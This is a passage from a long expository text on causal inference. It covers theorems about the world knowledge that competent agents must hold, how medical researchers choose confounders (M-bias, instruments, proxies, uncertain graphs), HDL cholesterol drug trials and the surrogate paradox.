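The number of changes matters even more. The theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. Suppose the doctor only ever encounters three situations, in which all patients, no patients, or the usual proportion have taken antibiotics. The doctor can then decide well by following a card that lists the reserve drug for the first and third situations and the standard drug for the second. A doctor who follows the card can't say whether resistance after antibiotics is 51% or 99%. Richens and Everitt expect agents that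 cope with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They do not prove how much.

The far extreme is an agent with one goal in an environment that never changes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much this agent's behaviour reveals about the environment. Their environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. If all environments are equally probable at the start, learning which policy is best cuts the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

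With 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, each of which could take many bits to write down. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether summed over a fixed period, discounted or averaged over time. It applies to agents that see the whole state and choose actions without using memory or randomness. It measures only the amount of information, so it cannot show which variables the information is about.

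Whether to include an ancestor in a model depends partly on whether it is likely to change. The farmer need only allow for an average amount of leaf disease, unless the disease might spread.

### Decisions that change the environment

The first assumption excludes most of what people and robots do, since their actions usually work by changing the world. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to such decisions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequences of these decisions in 2025.

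Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach. They leave the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and has to achieve sequences of up to n subgoals. Its success rate on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. They prove that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability P, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, to within

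```
error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The proof again relies on finding the point where an agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot must commit to one of two goals, either that a stiff door opens on at most k of the next 100 pushes or that it opens on more than k. When k is low, a competent robot chooses "more than k". If it switches to "at most k" at around k = 70, we can infer that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

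Long sequences make the estimate precise even when the agent often fails. For P = 0.5 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents did not meet the theorem's condition because they failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

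An agent that cares only about the next state does not need a model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that chooses optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer cannot infer them from its behaviour. The doctor also acted only once, but in that example the observer could measure the probabilities by mixing interventions in any proportion. In a fixed environment, the observer uses long sequences of goals to measure them instead.

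This version requires less causal knowledge than the original theorem. If two variables change at the same moment, almost any table of transition probabilities fits a causal arrow between them in either direction. The agent can plan for any goal without knowing which direction is right, but it would need to know the direction if someone intervened on one of the variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

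However, the agent has to model more variables. Its goals range over every state of the environment, so it can't leave out any part of the state, just as a program that must handle every possible reward has to keep the clock. The theorem does not justify keeping only the ancestors of one goal, because it assumes an agent with many goals.

### Hidden states and average performance

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes two strong conditions, that the agent be competent on every goal and that it see the whole state. The agent needs low regret only on average over a set of prediction tasks, and it may choose partly at random.

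When part of the state is hidden, simple bets on whether something will happen are not enough to recover its probability. An agent should bet on rain whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi's solution is to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then to vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. (This is the root-mean-square error.)

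The recovered model gives the probabilities of future observations given planned actions, and need not include the hidden variables that produce those observations. This weakens the claim that agents must model all ancestors, because an agent can use a correct prediction without modeling the causes of what it predicts, as in the example of the waiter and the cook. The agent in the original theorem must model more because it has to respond correctly when somebody changes the hidden variables themselves.

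Nayebi also proves that agents sometimes need memory. Suppose that one bet wins 75% of the time after one history, and the opposite bet wins 75% of the time after another. If the latest observation is the same in both cases and the agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent wins only 50% of the time on average. Likewise, the farmer can interpret this week's wilted leaves correctly only by remembering whether the soil was moist when leaves wilted last week.

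The agent must know only the distinctions that its tasks test, and only where confusing them would hurt its performance significantly. For example, a farmer whose irrigation runs on a fixed timer can forget how the leaves looked last week and do just as well.

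## Choosing what to adjust for in a medical study

To find out how many accidents a wet road causes, the town's planner had to compare wet and dry roads at the same level of rain. Medical researchers have to make the same kind of comparison when they estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome from patients' records, without a randomised trial. The records contain dozens of other variables, called covariates, and the researchers must decide which ones to hold fixed.

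Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones. Without the drug, 30% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die, and the drug lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. In the hospital's records, 19% of treated patients die but only 16% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to do harm.

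Adjusting for severity corrects the mistake. The researchers compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, then average the results over all patients:

```
P(death | do(drug = a))
  = Σₛ P(death | drug = a, severity = s) × P(severity = s)
```

This gives 15% with the drug and 20% without it, which is the true effect.

A set of covariates is sufficient if adjusting for it removes all the confounding. Someone with the complete causal graph can find such a set with Pearl's back-door criterion. A set of pre-treatment covariates meets this criterion if it blocks every back-door path, which is a path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. But researchers rarely have the complete graph, and Ikram (2019) notes in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* that published studies vary enormously in how they deal with confounding.

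### Two questions about each covariate

VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule for researchers who know only part of the graph:

- Adjust for each pre-treatment covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both.
- Leave out any covariate known to be an instrument, meaning that it affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome.
- Add any proxy for an unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

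The first part on its own is called the disjunctive cause criterion. It selects the measured pre-treatment variables that are ancestors of the treatment or the outcome. If the treatment affects the outcome, all the treatment's causes are also ancestors of the outcome, so the rule selects the same variables that the ancestor criterion would keep from the pre-treatment data. The rule includes ancestors of either one because researchers don't know in advance whether the treatment has an effect.

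*A new criterion for confounder selection* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2011) proves that, whatever the true causal graph, if any subset of the measured covariates is sufficient to control for confounding, then adjusting for all the measured covariates that cause the treatment or the outcome is also sufficient. To apply this to 20 covariates, researchers answer 40 yes-or-no questions, asking of each covariate whether it causes the treatment and whether it causes the outcome. To draw the full graph, they would also have to decide, for each of the 190 pairs of covariates, whether one affects the other and in which direction.

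Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, give a short proof, which assumes that influences along different paths never cancel exactly. Suppose researchers adjust for every measured cause of the treatment or the outcome, and a back-door path stays open. Every variable on an open path is a direct or indirect cause of one of the path's ends or of a variable the researchers adjusted for. Since they adjusted only for causes of the treatment or the outcome, every variable on the path must be such a cause too. They have therefore already adjusted for any measured variable on the path, which would have closed the path unless that variable was a collider. So every variable on the path between the treatment and the outcome is either a collider or unmeasured.

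Leaving out a collider that also causes the treatment or the outcome closes one path but opens another. Suppose exercise shares one unmeasured cause with the treatment and a different one with the outcome, and also affects the outcome directly. Adjusting for exercise creates a correlation between the two unmeasured causes. Without that adjustment, the first unmeasured cause confounds the comparison through exercise. No set of measured covariates is sufficient in this case, and the theorem can't be used to decide which choice is less bad.

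A more familiar rule is to adjust only for common causes of the treatment and the outcome. This works if researchers can measure all of them, but it can fail when one is missing. Suppose poverty makes patients less likely to get a drug and more likely to smoke, and smoking makes the disease worse. If the study recorded smoking but not poverty, researchers following the common-cause rule would adjust for nothing, because smoking doesn't affect who gets the drug. Under VanderWeele's rule, they would adjust for smoking, which blocks the path from poverty to the disease.

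The rule covers only pre-treatment covariates because the treatment may affect the outcome partly through later ones, as rain did through the wet road. The timing is sometimes unclear. In a study of exercise and heart disease, body mass index could be a result of past exercise or a reason people exercise less. If a study measures people repeatedly, VanderWeele suggests adjusting for body mass index measured one round before exercise.

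### M-bias

Many statisticians prefer to adjust for everything recorded before treatment, because a randomised trial would balance all of it. Donald Rubin defended this practice, and Judea Pearl objected with an example about smoking and lung cancer. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, re-examine it:

```
Attitude to social norms → Smoking
Attitude to social norms → Seat-belt use
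Attitude to health → Seat-belt use
Attitude to health → Lung cancer
```

Suppose the two attitudes are independent and unmeasured, and smoking is harmless. Smoking and lung cancer are then uncorrelated, because seat-belt use is a collider on the only path between them. But among people who wear seat belts, those who care little about social norms probably wear them for their health. Comparing people with the same seat-belt habits therefore creates a correlation between the attitudes, and so between smoking and cancer. This is called M-bias, after the shape of the graph when the attitudes are drawn at the top.

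VanderWeele's rule excludes seat-belt use, since it causes neither smoking nor cancer. The ancestor criterion would allow it as an easily measured proxy for attitude to health, which is an ancestor of lung cancer. Including it would be reasonable when predicting who gets cancer. But adjusting for a proxy for something that causes cancer and not smoking can bias an estimate of smoking's effect, so VanderWeele recommends only proxies for common causes of smoking and cancer.

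Researchers can also create M-bias by choosing whom to study. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) describes a study of the effects of preterm delivery that included only mothers without diabetes. Unmeasured socioeconomic status might affect both diabetes and preterm delivery. If something else affects both diabetes and the outcome, restricting the study this way creates the same bias as adjusting for diabetes.

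The bias is usually small, however. Ding and Miratrix calculate it for linear models in which every variable has variance 1. If norms affect smoking and seat-belt use with strengths a and b, and health attitudes affect seat-belt use and cancer with strengths c and d, then

```
bias from adjusting = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)
```

When all four strengths are 0.3, this is only −0.008. It becomes serious only when the relationships are very strong.

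Plausible changes to the example's assumptions can also reverse its conclusion. Income and family background probably affect both attitudes, which would make them correlated. If that correlation and the strengths a, b and c are all 0.2, there is some confounding before adjustment, and adjusting for seat-belt use reduces it by 29%. People's attitude to health probably also affects whether they smoke. With that arrow added and all strengths equal, adjusting is always better. Ding and Miratrix found similar complications in three other published examples of M-bias and concluded that adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable in linear models except in extreme cases.

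So VanderWeele's rule can give a worse answer than adjusting for everything. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that some measured set of variables is sufficient. When the attitudes are correlated and unmeasured, no measured set is. Guo and colleagues warn that the rule can do worse whenever that assumption fails. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) recommends the rule but acknowledges the same limitation.

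### Instruments

Now suppose the hospital did not record severity, and the drug is plentiful on a random half of days. On those days, doctors give it to 90% of severe patients and 50% of mild ones. On other days, they give it to 50% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones.

```
Drug supply → Drug → Death
Severity → Drug
Severity → Death
```

Supply is an ancestor of death because it affects who gets the drug. It has no other connection with death, so it is an instrument. Without adjustment, the drug appears to raise the death rate by 3 points when it lowers it by 5, an error of 8 points. Adjusting for supply increases the apparent harm to 4.5 points and the error to 9.5.

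Chance variation in supply makes the records slightly like a randomised trial, because some patients get the drug for reasons unrelated to their health. Adjusting for supply removes this variation. On days with the same supply, the doctors' choices depend more on severity, so the treated and untreated patients differ more.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the size of the increase in linear models. Give every variable variance 1, and let c be the strength of the instrument's effect on the treatment. The instrument accounts for a share c² of the treatment's variance but for none of its covariance with the unmeasured confounder. Adjusting removes that share of the variance and leaves the covariance as it was, so

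```
bias after adjusting = bias before adjusting / (1 − c²)
```

Adjusting for an instrument with strength 0.7 nearly doubles any existing bias. If there was no bias, adjusting leaves the estimate correct on average but less precise.

Adjusting for a covariate that affects the treatment strongly and the outcome only weakly can also increase bias. Suppose a covariate affects the treatment with strength 0.7, and unmeasured confounding contributes a bias of 0.16. By Pearl's formula, adjusting for the covariate reduces the total bias only if its direct effect on the outcome is at least 0.22, assuming that effect adds bias in the same direction as the unmeasured confounding. Choosing covariates because they predict who gets treated is therefore risky, although a 2007 article in a leading medical journal, quoted by Pearl, recommended it. Pearl would give priority to covariates that matter for the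 outcome.

In nonlinear models, adjusting for an instrument doesn't always amplify bias. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, prove that it does with yes-or-no variables when the instrument and the confounder both make treatment more likely, neither changes the size of the other's effect on treatment, and the confounder shifts the outcome in one direction. They also find exceptions when the instrument and the confounder interact. Pearl gives a nonlinear case in which adjusting for an instrument reduces bias, and another in which it creates bias where there was none.

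Researchers seldom know that a covariate is an instrument, because they would have to rule out every other connection with the outcome. VanderWeele therefore recommends leaving out only known instruments, and expects these to be rare.

Even when researchers should not adjust for an instrument, it can still belong in their model. On days with plentiful supplies, patients are 40 percentage points more likely to get the drug, and the death rate is 16.5% instead of 18.5%. Since supply affects death only through the drug, dividing the 2-point fall by 0.4 gives the true 5-point effect, without anyone measuring severity. (Researchers used genetic variants as instruments in this way to study HDL cholesterol.) Whether to include a variable in the model and whether to hold it fixed are separate decisions:

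| Variable | Ancestor of the outcome? | Adjust for it when estimating the total effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease | Yes | Yes |
| Drug supply | Yes | No, if it is known to be an instrument |
| Drug level in the blood after treatment | Yes | No, because it carries the effect |
| Seat-belt use, in Pearl's graph | No | No |
| A test result that reflects severity | No | Usually, if severity is unmeasured |

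### Adjusting for an imperfect proxy

A small linear example shows how much a proxy can help. Let U be an unmeasured confounder with variance 1. The treatment is T = U + noise and the outcome is Y = U + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. The treatment has no effect on the outcome.

Researchers who fit a straight line to predict Y from T get a slope of Cov(T, Y) / Var(T) = 1/2, so they would conclude that each unit of treatment raises the outcome by 0.5. Now suppose they have a proxy W = U + noise, where this noise has variance s. Ding and Miratrix give the standard formula for the slope on T when the prediction also uses W:

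```
slope = (Cov(Y,T) Var(W) − Cov(Y,W) Cov(W,T))
        / (Var(T) Var(W) − Cov(W,T)²)
      = ((1 + s) − 1) / (2(1 + s) − 1)
      = s / (1 + 2s)
```

| Adjustment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Proxy with noise variance 1 | 0.33 |
| Proxy with noise variance 0.1 | 0.08 |
| U itself | 0 |

Adjusting for a proxy that is half noise removes only a third of the bias. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2011) defines a "surrogate confounder" as a variable that reduces bias without eliminating it. Proxies usually reduce bias, but VanderWeele warns that they sometimes increase it.

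Imperfect proxies are hard to avoid in medicine. The blog post *Barren proxies* points out that a glucose meter measures a drop of blood that has left the body, so the glucose in that drop can't affect the patient's health, just as particles trapped in an air-pollution monitor can't harm anyone's lungs. By this standard, nearly every measured variable is a proxy. What matters is how closely the measurement follows the real cause, including when somebody intervenes.

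### Using two proxies to remove the bias

Adjusting for more proxies reduces the error. Two proxies with independent noise of variance 1 bring the estimate down to 0.25, and ten bring it down to 0.08. Another method can get exactly 0 from just two proxies, at least with unlimited data.

The researchers first predict W from T and the second proxy, Z, and then predict Y from T and the predicted W. In the example, the best prediction of W from T and Z is (T + Z)/3. This is also the best prediction of U and of Y, because the noise in W and the noise in Y are both unrelated to T and Z. Once the researchers include the predicted W, T adds nothing to the prediction of Y, so the slope on T is 0. If the treatment had an effect, the slope would equal that effect.

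This is a simple case of proximal inference, which Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, describe in general. Instead of fitting straight lines, researchers look for a "bridge function" b(w, t) that satisfies

```
E[Y | T = t, Z = z] = Σ_w b(w, t) × P(W = w | T = t, Z = z)
```

for every t and z. The average outcome if everyone received treatment t is then the sum of b(w, t) × P(W = w) over all values of w. In the example, b(w, t) = w works.

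The method needs strong assumptions about the proxies:

- Z has no connection with the outcome except through U and the treatment. A test that the doctor used to choose the treatment could qualify.
- W has no connection with the treatment or with Z except through U. A test that the doctor did act on would not qualify.
- U, together with any other measured covariates, would be sufficient if researchers could observe it.
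- The proxies vary enough with U to distinguish its values. If a disease has three hidden stages, a test with only two possible results is too coarse.

Proximal inference thus relies on assumptions about how researchers' proxies fail, instead of the assumption that they have measured every confounder. These assumptions can easily be wrong. If the same laboratory error affects both tests, W and Z are connected by a path that does not pass through U. When half of the noise variance in each test is shared, the two-step estimate in the example is 0.25 instead of 0.

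### When the graph is uncertain

VanderWeele's rule still requires researchers to know whether each covariate affects the treatment or the outcome. Malinsky (2024) argues in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* that researchers who are unsure should prefer a causal graph with more arrows. Omitting an arrow means assuming that one variable does not directly affect another, and if that assumption is false, researchers can fail to adjust for a confounder.

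An unnecessary arrow does no such harm if every variable is measured. Suppose the assumed graph contains all the arrows of the true graph and some extra ones. Malinsky shows that any set that is sufficient in the assumed graph is also sufficient in the true one. Every path in the true graph also exists in the assumed graph, so a set that closes all the back-door paths in the assumed graph also closes those in the true one. However, the extra arrows make the estimate less precise.

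Standard methods for learning a graph from data tend to make the more dangerous mistake, which is leaving out a link that should be there. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link whenever a statistical test fails to find a correlation, either overall or among cases that are alike in some other variables. But a small study can easily miss a real correlation. Malinsky instead removes a link only when the data show that the correlation is smaller than a chosen threshold.

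Malinsky compared the methods on simulated graphs with ten variables and many links. The usual method missed up to 40% of the true links, even in large samples. In one typical case, the true graph had 30 links, the usual method found 19, and the cautious method kept 38 of the 45 possible links. The data often fit several graphs, so each method produced a range of estimated effects. With 5,000 observations, the average squared distance from the range to the benchmark effect was 0.005 for the cautious method and 0.022 for the usual one, but the cautious method's ranges were about 16 times as wide.

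Malinsky tried both methods on US survey data from 3,255 older adults to study whether PFNA, an industrial chemical, affects average blood sugar. Body mass index and kidney disease could be confounders or could carry part of the effect. The usual method removed 20 of 28 possible links and left PFNA unconnected to blood sugar, which Malinsky considered implausible. The cautious method removed only six links and did not establish which covariates were confounders. The graphs it left possible gave 16 different estimates of the effect, the largest about 4.5 times the smallest.

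Adding arrows is also less safe when there is unmeasured confounding. Suppose the researchers with no record of severity add an arrow from drug supply to death, just in case. Supply now looks like an ordinary confounder, and if they adjust for it, their error grows from 8 points to 9.5. Malinsky's result does not cover this case, because severity is unmeasured. If a denser graph shows that no measured set is sufficient, Malinsky recommends calculating a range of possible effects, or testing how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about hidden confounders. Graph software may reject the set chosen by VanderWeele's rule for the same reason. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* argues that abandoning the set for that reason could be unwise, since almost every study without random assignment has some unmeasured confounding.

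Adjusting for many covariates also makes it harder to find comparable patients. Ten yes-or-no covariates divide patients into 1,024 groups. A study of 3,000 people would average about three per group, and in many groups everyone or no one will have received the treatment. Researchers can use a statistical model to estimate the missing comparisons, but the answer then depends on whether the model's assumed form is correct.

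Statistical tests can shorten the list of covariates, but they can't replace causal knowledge. One popular method keeps a covariate if adjusting for it changes the estimated effect by more than 10%. When applied to one covariate at a time, this method could select a collider, because adjusting for a collider can also change the estimate. Another method starts with all the covariates and drops those that no longer help predict the outcome. VanderWeele notes that this gives a sufficient set only if the original list was sufficient and every test reached the right answer. If researchers then use the same data to estimate the effect, the usual confidence intervals are not valid.

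Observational data alone can't show whether the chosen covariates are sufficient to control for confounding. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) offers a test that researchers can apply after choosing their covariates, but the test requires its own assumptions.

Researchers who are still planning a study must also decide what to measure. Guo and colleagues consider VanderWeele's rule too permissive at this stage, because a treatment and an outcome have far more causes than anyone could record. They suggest that researchers first list common causes of the two, then check which ones they can measure. This still depends on someone thinking of the right causes, which took a very long time with scurvy.

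## HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. A standard blood test measures how much is in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and how much is in high-density lipoprotein (HDL), in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and many doctors therefore expected that raising it would prevent heart attacks. Drug companies tested this on tens of thousands of patients and found that raising HDL cholesterol did not prevent heart attacks.

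The correlation is well established. *Major Lipids, Apolipoproteins, and Risk of Vascular Disease* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2009) combined 68 studies that followed 302,430 people with no vascular disease at the start. Each year, about 6.4 people per thousand developed coronary heart disease in the third with the lowest HDL, compared with 2.4 in the third with the highest. After adjustment for other blood fats and the usual risk factors, each additional 15 mg/dL of HDL was still associated with a 22% lower risk.

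HDL also had a plausible way to protect against heart attacks. It can pick up cholesterol from artery walls and carry it to the liver, while LDL deposits cholesterol in the walls. A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. According to *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management* (Barter, 2009), blocking CETP raises HDL, lowers LDL and, in rabbits, inhibits atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty plaque in arteries.

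But HDL also tends to be low in people who smoke, are overweight or have diabetes, all of which cause heart attacks in other ways. Researchers can measure these things only imperfectly, so some confounding may remain after adjustment. If "metabolic health" stands for all these other causes, the correlation fits either of two graphs:

```
HDL protects:      Metabolic health → HDL → Heart attack
                   Metabolic health → Heart attack

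HDL is a proxy:    Metabolic health → HDL
                   Metabolic health → Heart attack
```

### Using genes to test causation

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance determines which. Someone who inherits a variant that raises HDL has higher HDL from birth, but no particular reason to smoke less or exercise more. Comparing carriers with non-carriers is therefore a little like a randomised trial that began at conception. Epidemiologists call this Mendelian randomisation, and the variant serves as an instrument, like the hospital's drug supply. If HDL prevents heart attacks, carriers should have fewer of them, by an amount that depends on how much the variant raises their HDL.

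*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) studied a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers have about 5.5 mg/dL more HDL than non-carriers and similar levels of other blood fats. The usual correlation between HDL and heart attacks predicts that carriers would have 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Their odds were only 1% lower in a comparison of 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. The 95% confidence interval ran from 12% lower to 11% higher, so it only just excluded the predicted benefit.

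The same researchers then combined 14 common genetic variants that affect HDL alone. In ordinary cohort data, people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had 38% lower odds of a heart attack. When the difference in HDL came from the variants, the odds were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 26% higher. The interval allows a modest benefit, but not one as large as the 38% in the cohort data. The method does detect real causes such as LDL, for which the odds per standard deviation were 54% higher in the cohort data and 113% higher when the difference came from genetic variants.

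Variants in the CETP gene are not valid instruments for HDL, because people with less active CETP have lower LDL as well as higher HDL. These people have some protection from heart disease, but *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a poster from the maker of a CETP drug, cites genetic studies and reanalyses of trials that attribute this protection to the lower LDL.

### Raising HDL with drugs

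The first large test of a CETP inhibitor was the ILLUMINATE trial of torcetrapib, in 15,067 patients at high risk. All took a statin, the standard LDL-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. Both changes should have helped, but patients on torcetrapib had a 25% higher risk of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher risk of death, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

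Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), blood pressure did not easily explain the deaths, because patients with larger increases died less often than those with smaller ones. This is weak evidence, since the trial did not randomize the size of the increase. The investigators also suspected aldosterone and CETP inhibition itself, but could not establish the cause. Because torcetrapib changed much besides HDL, ILLUMINATE could not show whether HDL protects against heart attacks.

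Dalcetrapib came closer to changing HDL alone, because it barely affects LDL. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial (2012), 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency received either dalcetrapib or a placebo. HDL rose by roughly 30% more on the drug than on placebo, but 8.3% of patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event, compared with 8.0% on placebo.

Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL without blocking CETP. The HPS2-THRIVE trial followed 25,673 patients with vascular disease for 3.9 years, as the American College of Cardiology's *HPS2-THRIVE* (2014) reports. Half took niacin with laropiprant, which reduces the skin flushing niacin causes. Major vascular events occurred in 13.2% of them and 13.7% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. The treated patients had more infections and bleeding. In an editorial quoted in Healio's *HPS2-THRIVE published*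 (2015), the cardiologist Donald Lloyd-Jones wrote that this trial and earlier ones "seriously undermine the hypothesis that HDL cholesterol is a causal risk factor."

Then the REVEAL trial (2017) of anacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, succeeded. Among 30,449 patients followed for about four years, 10.8% of those on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, but it also lowered the cholesterol outside HDL by 18%.

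A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. If the correlation in the cohorts were entirely causal, each extra 15 mg/dL of HDL would cut events by 22%. For LDL, the lipid researcher Kausik Ray gave a similar rule in an interview with Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*: each reduction of 38 mg/dL cuts events by 22%. Applying both rules to the four trials gives:

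| Drug | Change in HDL (mg/dL) | Change in LDL (mg/dL) | Events expected from HDL | Events expected from LDL | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +35 | −20 | −44% | −12% | +25% |
| Dalcetrapib | +12 | about 0 | −18% | 0% | +4% |
| Niacin | +6 | −10 | −9% | −6% | −4% |
| Anacetrapib | +43 | −17 | −51% | −11% | −9% |

(The LDL figure for anacetrapib includes all non-HDL cholesterol.) For the last three drugs, the change in LDL alone predicts the result about as well as can be expected, while the change in HDL predicts benefits that mostly did not occur. Niacin is the least informative of the drugs because it changed HDL so little. Neither LDL nor HDL predicts the result for torcetrapib.

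LDL does not explain every result. In the ACCELERATE trial (2017) of 12,092 patients, evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 31% and more than doubled HDL, yet had no effect on cardiovascular events. The trial lasted only a little over two years, which may have been too short for lower LDL to make a difference. The results for HDL are more consistent, since no trial in this series produced anything like the benefit that the cohorts implied.

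### Obicetrapib and what is still disputed

The newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is the first to be approved. It follows a string of failures in large trials, according to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*. The European Commission approved it in September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). The approval is for lowering LDL. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) bases its recommendation on two year-long trials in which LDL fell, and does not mention HDL.

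Obicetrapib nevertheless greatly raises HDL. ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk* reports that HDL rose by 68 mg/dL, or 140%, while LDL fell by 34 mg/dL, compared with 4 mg/dL on placebo. The figures come from *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025), an analysis of 2,884 patients treated for a year. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the drug's developer, says that patients on obicetrapib had 23% fewer major events. But only 123 patients had any event, so the difference could easily be chance.

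The PREVAIL trial, with more than 9,500 patients, should provide better evidence. NewAmsterdam planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. Unless the trial stops early for success, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*.

Success in PREVAIL would not by itself show that raising HDL prevents heart attacks, because lower LDL could also explain it. If LDL and HDL change as much as they did in the earlier trials, Ray's rule predicts that the fall in LDL will cut events by about 18%. If the correlation between HDL and heart attacks were causal, the rise in HDL alone would cut events by about two thirds. If events fell by only about 18%, lower LDL would explain nearly all of the benefit.

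The remaining dispute is mostly about what HDL particles do. The usual blood test measures the cholesterol in these particles, which may be a poor guide to how well they remove cholesterol from arteries. In *Apolipoprotein A1 Infusions and Cardiovascular Outcomes after Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Gibson and co-authors (2024) tried to improve that removal directly by giving infusions of HDL's main protein, or a placebo, to 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack. Within 90 days, 4.8% of the treated patients had died of cardiovascular causes or had another heart attack or a stroke, compared with 5.2% of the placebo group. The difference was not statistically significant. The infusions might still have a small benefit, or help people who are treated earlier.

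### Surrogate endpoints

A trial that counts heart attacks needs thousands of patients and several years, whereas a drug's effect on cholesterol can be measured within weeks. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. HDL would have been a dangerously misleading surrogate in trials of torcetrapib, because the drug raised HDL but increased cardiovascular events and deaths.

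Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To check this, researchers look for a treatment that affects the surrogate, a surrogate that predicts the outcome, and the following equality:

```
P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)
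```

In other words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient was treated doesn't help them predict the outcome. This holds if the surrogate d-separates treatment from outcome on a causal graph. For that, all of the treatment's effect must pass through the surrogate, and the surrogate and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause.

A hypothetical drug shows how badly a good predictor can fail this test. Suppose half of people have good metabolic health and half have poor metabolic health. Without treatment, 5% of the first group and 13% of the second will have a heart attack. HDL is high in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but it has no effect on heart attacks itself. The drug raises HDL to a high level in half of the people who would otherwise have low HDL. It also raises blood pressure, which adds 2 percentage points to everyone's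 heart attack risk.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| People with high HDL | 50% | 75% |
| Heart attacks among people with high HDL | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Heart attacks among people with low HDL | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| Heart attacks overall | 9% | 11% |

Researchers who had only the untreated figures and the new share of people with high HDL would predict a heart attack rate of 0.75 × 6.6 + 0.25 × 11.4 = 7.8%, but the true rate is 11%. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a drug improves a surrogate, better surrogate values go with better outcomes, and the drug still makes the outcome worse. Researchers would not notice the problem from the treated column, since high HDL predicts fewer heart attacks there too.

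Prentice's equality fails here, because people with high HDL have a risk of 6.6% without the drug and 10.2% with it. Even if the drug had no effect on blood pressure, the risk with it would be 8.2%, because the drug gives high HDL to many people with poor metabolic health. HDL is a collider between the drug and metabolic health, so comparing treated and untreated people with the same HDL makes a harmless drug look harmful.

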